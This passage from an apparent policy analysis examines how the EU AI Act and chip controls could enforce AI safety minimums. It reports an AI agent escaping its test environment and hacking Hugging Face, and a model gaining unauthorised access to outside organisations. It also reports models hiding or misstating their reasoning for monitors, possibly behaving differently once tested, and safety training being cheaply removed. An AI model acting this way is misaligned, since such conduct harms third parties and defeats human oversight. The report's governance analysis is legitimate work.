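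DeepSeek is harder still to keep out, because it publishes its weights. In the week of the Italian order, Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their cloud services. Italian companies could use it there without sending data to China, which met the privacy regulator's concern about where the data went. If the concern had been that the model itself was dangerous, blocking DeepSeek's app would have achieved very little.

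### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the office preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers only if the dialogues failed.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of the requests concerned copyright. A smaller group of leading developers had to describe how they prevent the theft of their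 models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The AI Office has put its hardest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI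 Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had already raised the possibility of a recall in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned one in connection with particular incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission itself was more cautious, saying it had only asked for information and was still assessing the answers.

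Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission's best reply is probably that developers must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its model to break into anyone's systems. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have much less power over accidents before release, and perhaps none over models never offered for sale.

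The AI Office is small for its workload. About 40 of its 140 staff dealt with safety, Agence Europe reported, which is little more than one for each company that received a request. The office was adding 38 people to monitor developers including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained in the autumn that enforcement fell short of what he wanted.

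In an open letter to EU leaders, a group of researchers and civil society organisations criticised the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Commission can demand access to a model and run its own evaluations, which is more than most governments can do with a foreign developer. But it still depends on documents from developers in California or China for information about their compute use and security.

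### The postponement and American pressure

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the EU postponed another large part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. These systems are either used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the first group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before the original 2 August 2026 start date.

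American officials had been attacking European technology rules throughout this period. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American companies. In December the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face retaliation, including Spotify, SAP and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the technology rules, from entering the country. Trump threatened tariffs again after the EU fined Google in July 2026, according to Stan.

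The threat to withhold chips is especially relevant to the design of an AI backstop because it came from the home government of most leading developers and was aimed at a regulator. Treaty drafters usually imagine members withholding chips from a country that refuses to join.

American pressure may have contributed to the postponement, but most of the threats concerned competition law, online content and digital taxes. Europeans also had their own reasons for delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

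The American explanation also fits poorly with what the EU chose to postpone. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, which burden many European manufacturers, banks and employers, but kept the timetable for the duties on models with systemic risk, which fall mainly on American developers. The same deal strengthened the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). Unlike the global minimum tax, the Act has no exemption for American companies.

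Pressure could still affect how strictly the Commission enforces the rules, which outsiders can't easily observe. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised *New York Times* interviews which found that the Commission had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation and was weighing the economic and geopolitical risks if other countries did not follow. The Commission kept fining American companies under its other technology laws while the threats continued, so it is not simply afraid to act. A fine or restriction on an American frontier model would be a more serious test of its willingness to enforce the rules.

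### Does a large market export its rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford has argued since 2012 that the EU often regulates companies beyond its borders without a treaty, which she calls the Brussels effect. A company that needs its European customers follows the EU's rule when serving them. If running two versions of the product is expensive, the company applies the rule everywhere. Microsoft, for example, extended the main rights in the EU's 2018 privacy law to its customers worldwide.

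Some of this logic suits frontier models well. A developer normally trains one model and sells it in every country, so by evaluating the model for Europe, it also learns what the model might do in Brazil. If the evaluation costs €10 million and the developer expects €500 million in European sales, it will pay for the evaluation, and the rest of the world benefits at no extra cost.

Now suppose the test finds a problem that takes a month to fix, and that the model would earn €100 million a month worldwide, €15 million of it in Europe. Delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer €100 million, while delaying it only in Europe would cost €15 million. A developer that cared only about money would release the model elsewhere on schedule, so the EU's rule can make a developer aware of a danger without making it take precautions outside Europe.

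Companies' behavior so far is consistent with this. In April 2023, while Italy was blocking ChatGPT, OpenAI let users everywhere keep their conversations out of its training data. It targeted other changes by region, giving people in Europe a formal way to object to the use of their personal data and Italians an age check. The delayed products in the table above were late in Europe and on time elsewhere. Clear cases of the AI Act changing how a developer tests its models worldwide are hard to find. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so any new case would be hard to attribute to the AI Act alone.

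Bradford's effect can also occur when other governments copy the EU's law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category resembling the EU's high-risk systems and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But none of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined has copied the Act's duty to evaluate models, which is the part closest to a safety minimum.

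Alex Engler, then at Brookings, predicted in 2022 that the Act would have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect, because companies could adapt many AI systems to local rules. He was writing about systems for uses such as hiring, before general-purpose models became the main concern. His prediction has held up reasonably well for features and release dates, but less well for the evaluation of a single model used worldwide.

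Europe's bargaining position is also weaker in AI than in chemicals or cars, where it has large producers. If the Commission ordered a leading American model off the European market, European companies would lose a tool that competitors elsewhere could still use, and Mistral could not fully replace it. A withdrawal would become more disruptive as European hospitals, banks and ministries rely more on such models. If a developer expects the Commission to avoid that disruption, the fine is the only penalty it has to take seriously.

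## Which AI safety rules a backstop could enforce

The EU AI Act's duties for powerful models begin when a developer brings one to the European market. That timing works well for checking the finished model but poorly for checking how the developer trained it or who might steal it. AI laws and treaty drafts contain four main candidates for a safety minimum, and members of an agreement would need different backstops to enforce them.

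| Minimum | What members can observe from outside | Device most likely to reach it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | The model, once a developer offers it to them | Market-access condition | Models the developer never offers to members |
| Incident reporting | Incidents that affect somebody outside the company | Market-access condition with fines for concealment | Accidents that stay inside the laboratory |
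| Security of model weights | Very little until a stolen copy appears | Market-access condition or chip sales, tied to inspections | Theft by the holdout's own government |
| Limit on training | Large data centres, but not what they are computing | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips already in the country, and small or scattered training runs |

### What members could check

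Testing is the easiest of the four to enforce, because a member's regulator can test any model that a foreign developer wants to sell in that member's market. The regulator must then check that customers get the model it tested, since a developer could pass with one version and serve another. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype that lets an outsider verify that an answer came from a particular model without seeing the model's weights, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra. Anthropic has no plans to deploy the prototype.

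Test results may also become less reliable as models improve. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for human monitors. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

Members would hear about some incidents without the developer's help. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face could raise the alarm. For accidents inside a laboratory, members would depend on the developer's honesty. Suppose that disclosing an accident costs a developer $50 million in lost business, and that members discover one in five concealed accidents. The fine for concealment must then exceed $250 million to make disclosure cheaper. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion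 of sales is $600 million, which would be enough in this case but not if disclosure cost more than $120 million, as it might after a very serious accident.

Developers already want to keep their model weights away from competitors, so they have a reason to accept a security minimum. But an inspector would have to enter the data centre to check their security, and the holdout's government might refuse, especially if it wanted a copy of the model for itself. For developers that publish their weights, a strict security minimum would amount to a ban on publishing.

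A training limit is the hardest rule to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that electricity use and heat can reveal large data centres but cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Smaller runs may not stand out. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than a large supermarket can use. Yet the training took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, well within the range where MIRI's draft treaty would require inspectors' approval.

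Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity, and Ansari cites a system that was 95 percent accurate. However, researchers have not systematically tested such systems against operators who disguise their work. Developers can also improve a model without a large training run, for example by fine-tuning an existing one, distilling a stronger one, or using more computing power for each answer.

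### When a developer would comply

Suppose a developer in a holdout has revenue of $20 billion a year, 35 percent of it from members, and keeps half of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. If members shut it out, it would lose:

$20 billion × 35% × 50% = $3.5 billion a year

If meeting the minimum costs $0.5 billion a year, the developer does $3 billion better by complying than by leaving.

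Compliance may also slow the developer down and let a rival reach an important capability first. Over one year, the developer therefore complies only if:

profit at stake > cost of compliance + (fall in the chance of being first × value of being first)

In the example, the product in brackets must stay below $3 billion. If being first is worth $30 billion, the developer will comply as long as its chance of being first falls by less than 10 percentage points. A fall of one percentage point would make it refuse if being first is worth $300 billion. Developers may well expect a prize that large, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. A longer exclusion would put more profit at stake, but a developer that expected to win the race might expect members to want its model back.

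The example's figures are plausible for a large American developer. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). On Sacra's figures, Anthropic had 52 percent of its revenue left after computing costs in the second quarter of 2026 and 42 percent in the third. Those costs include more than serving customers, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the margin. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but it was still far from profitable, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

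The Chinese developer MiniMax relies more on foreign customers but earns far less from them. It made 60.8 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to 卜, in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. That revenue was only $70.8 million, and at a gross margin of 17.9 percent, MiniMax would have lost about $13 million of gross profit by leaving every foreign market. If compliance had cost $50 million a year, or about $25 million over those six months, it would have done better to leave.

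But MiniMax is growing quickly. Its annualised revenue passed $800 million in August, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026). With the same foreign share and margin, it would risk losing about $87 million of gross profit a year by not complying, so compliance would be worth the cost.

The formula overstates the loss for a developer that is short of chips. Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. A developer in that position could leave member markets and use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere. If it recovered half of the lost profit this way, its loss in the example would be only $1.75 billion.

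Members could add pressure by withholding chips. If the shortage halved the developer's remaining $13 billion of revenue, its profit would fall by another $3.25 billion, for a total loss of $6.75 billion. The holdout's government could offset the pressure with a subsidy. For the United States or China, $3.5 billion a year would be a modest price for keeping a developer it considered essential to its defence.

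### Testing only the version that members buy

A developer can also do what Chinese steelmakers could do under the carbon charge, and comply only for what it sells to members. Suppose that testing this version costs $0.2 billion and does not delay the developer's stronger models, while testing every model costs $0.5 billion and does delay them. Its yearly gain, compared with leaving member markets, depends on how much the delay costs:

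| Developer's choice | Delay costs nothing | Delay costs $1 billion | Delay costs $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| Test only the version for members | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

The developer does best by testing only the version for members, even when delay costs nothing. If members make access depend on tests of all its models, the developer may hide one. If members have a one-in-five chance of finding the hidden model and would shut the developer out for a year, the expected loss from hiding it is $0.7 billion. Hiding the model saves $0.3 billion in testing, so the developer will hide it if the delay from testing would cost more than $0.4 billion. To deter this, members would have to get much better at finding hidden models or exclude offenders for much longer.

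### Models that stay inside a company or government

This problem already exists. More than two dozen sources cited by Mills say Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In November 2026, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Unreleased models were also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

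A company can profit from a model without selling access to it, by using it to develop a better model or by selling the software and scientific results it produces. A strict test before sale makes this more attractive, because the developer can use the model internally while its competitors wait for approval. Such a test could therefore move some of the most dangerous activity out of the regulator's sight. Anthropic itself told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

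Members would struggle to learn about such models. The public knows about the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI largely because employees talked to a reporter, which would be much riskier in China. Members could offer legal protection and visas to employees who report undeclared models. For some holdouts, this might produce better information than sending the developer a questionnaire.

Safety minimums are even harder to enforce on a government's own models. A military laboratory has no foreign sales to lose, and the state that would have to enforce the minimum is also its customer. Members could withhold chips, but a government can give its military first claim on whatever chips the country has. To do more, members would need an arms-control agreement in which the holdout accepts inspections.

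### Models anyone can download

A market-access condition has little force against a developer that gives its model away. MiniMax published the weights of its H3 video model in the summer of 2026. In just over three weeks, users downloaded it more than 24 million times and published over 300 modified versions, 财经网 reports. If members had then banned H3, they could have reduced MiniMax's revenue but not recalled the copies.

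Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The model was hosted by a company and accessed through its interface, so Gomes argues that restricting downloads misses much of the problem. This argument is only partly convincing, because a company can close the account of someone who misuses its hosted model, but nobody can withdraw a model that has been downloaded.

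Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards hidden use, citing chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. But the survey is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a law with large fines, because it concerns employees ignoring office rules.

Members have more control over businesses that use downloaded models. The American company Fireworks, for example, runs the Chinese model Kimi K3 for customers on computers in the United States, and the coding company Cursor built one of its own models on an earlier Kimi, according to Sacra. If the United States were a member, it could require both companies to use only tested models, though a criminal with a rented server would ignore the rule. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, might have its model tested so that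 such companies could keep using it.

### Goods made with AI

Members can set requirements for the AI inside a product, such as a robot's control system, because they can demand the model and test it. They have no comparable way to check AI that somebody used earlier to design the robot or write its manual. Similarly, customs officers cannot tell from finished software whether an untested model helped to write it. Even the programmer might not know which model a tool like Cursor's was built on.

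Marks of origin do not solve this, because developers with something to hide will leave them out. Anthropic's prototype for proving which model produced an answer could help honest exporters. But it could not prove that a product without such evidence was free of AI, so a customs officer would have to either admit the product or demand proof from every exporter, including those who used no AI.

This gap is tolerable for most dangers, because accounting software does not become hazardous just because an untested model wrote it. The main loss is that firms in member countries are at a competitive disadvantage, since firms in holdouts can use cheaper or stronger tools. Some members' firms would probably ask for protection or move, as with the carbon charge and finished steel goods.

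### Checks built into chips

Members could observe much more if chips kept records or enforced limits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining limits built into chips with a global chip registry, export controls and caps on production, so that governments could halt training above a chosen threshold. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and agrees that this is true of inspections, export controls and records kept by cloud companies, but finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty still need research.

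| Check | How it would work | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip answers timed signals from known servers | Near-term, in software |
| Secure processing | The chip certifies what program it ran | Needs research for use in AI governance |
| Metering | The chip counts its operations and stops at a limit | Needs research |
| Proof of training | The developer saves snapshots that inspectors can replay | Needs research |
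| Off-switch | The chip stops unless it receives a new licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Several governments must sign before a large run starts | Speculative |

Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in four thousandths of a second, the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in China. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The checks could expose chip smuggling but would not reveal what a chip was computing.

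An off-switch would do more. In one design, each chip has thousands of small circuits, each of which controls an essential function and needs its coded licence renewed regularly. About 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100. Nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of control. The H100 can already certify some of its work, but only one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

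Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Members that started now would wait five and a half to eight years. By then China may be making more of its own chips without the controls, and chips already in use would also lack them.

A holdout may also refuse chips that foreigners can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. Such controls are more promising for countries that want American chips and have no realistic alternative, including many where smugglers now operate.

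### What enforcement costs the members

A ban on an untested model may hurt members more than it hurts the developer. Suppose members' companies spend $7 billion a year on the model from the earlier example and get work worth $14 billion from it. If members ban it, each year their companies lose the $7 billion difference and the developer loses $3.5 billion. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests this pattern may be common, because producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value they create.

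If the companies can switch to a tested model that does 90 percent as much for the same price, their loss falls to $1.4 billion. Members can therefore afford a ban much more easily when at least one leading developer complies. That developer would also gain the excluded firm's customers, so it might defend the rule to its own government. If the United States and China both stayed outside the agreement and all their developers refused the test, members would have no such substitute.

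Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and co-wrote a proposal for promoting American AI exports, thinks middle powers need the best models and cannot build them. Without them, their companies would lose business to better-equipped competitors, and their governments would face attackers with stronger AI. Leicht also points out that countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, because a supplier can cut the service at any time. Allies may be able to tolerate a somewhat weaker model in many jobs, but the danger of a sudden cutoff is real, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

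Leicht recommends that middle powers sign long-term deals to host data centres in return for guaranteed access to models, and keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback. A capable fallback would also reduce what a country loses by banning untested models. But the deals would make such a ban harder if governments had to promise not to restrict the models they were buying.

### What other countries can withhold

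Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of the world's output but matter much less as AI customers. If every country outside the United States had refused Anthropic's models in 2025, the company would have kept about two thirds of its revenue. But such a loss would be hard to absorb now because, according to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, roughly half of it due before 2031.

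These countries also have few AI data centres to control. Gomes cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster capacity and China about 15 percent. If every other country licensed all large training runs on its territory, the licensing would cover only about a tenth of world capacity.

Their strongest chokepoints are earlier in the supply chain. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or servicing its lithography machines, but existing factories would keep producing for some time. South Korea could disrupt supply faster, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Both countries would face a strong response from the United States. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from San Diego, the Korean firms would lose some of their best customers, and South Korea relies on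 American troops for its defence. They would be safer acting together with Taiwan and Japan, though Taiwan depends on American protection even more.

Forethought proposes that middle powers trade chips and chipmaking equipment for access to American models, and threaten to supply China instead if Washington refuses. This might win them access, but it would be self-defeating as a way to enforce a safety minimum, because carrying out the threat would strengthen China, another holdout. Middle powers also can't easily use the same equipment to bargain for both access and safety. If the Netherlands has promised ASML's equipment in return for American models, it can't withhold that equipment when an American developer skips a safety test.

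Middle powers that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, could sell to both the United States and China on condition that new chips carry shared controls. Some designers of off-switches have suggested that a majority of a group of governments should approve each licence to run the chips, which would give Dutch and Korean officials a say over training in California as well as Shanghai. Washington would probably resist giving foreign governments a veto over its own data centres, and the technology is years away. In the meantime, middle powers could ask for something smaller in return for continued supplies, such as letting their own testers examine unreleased models.
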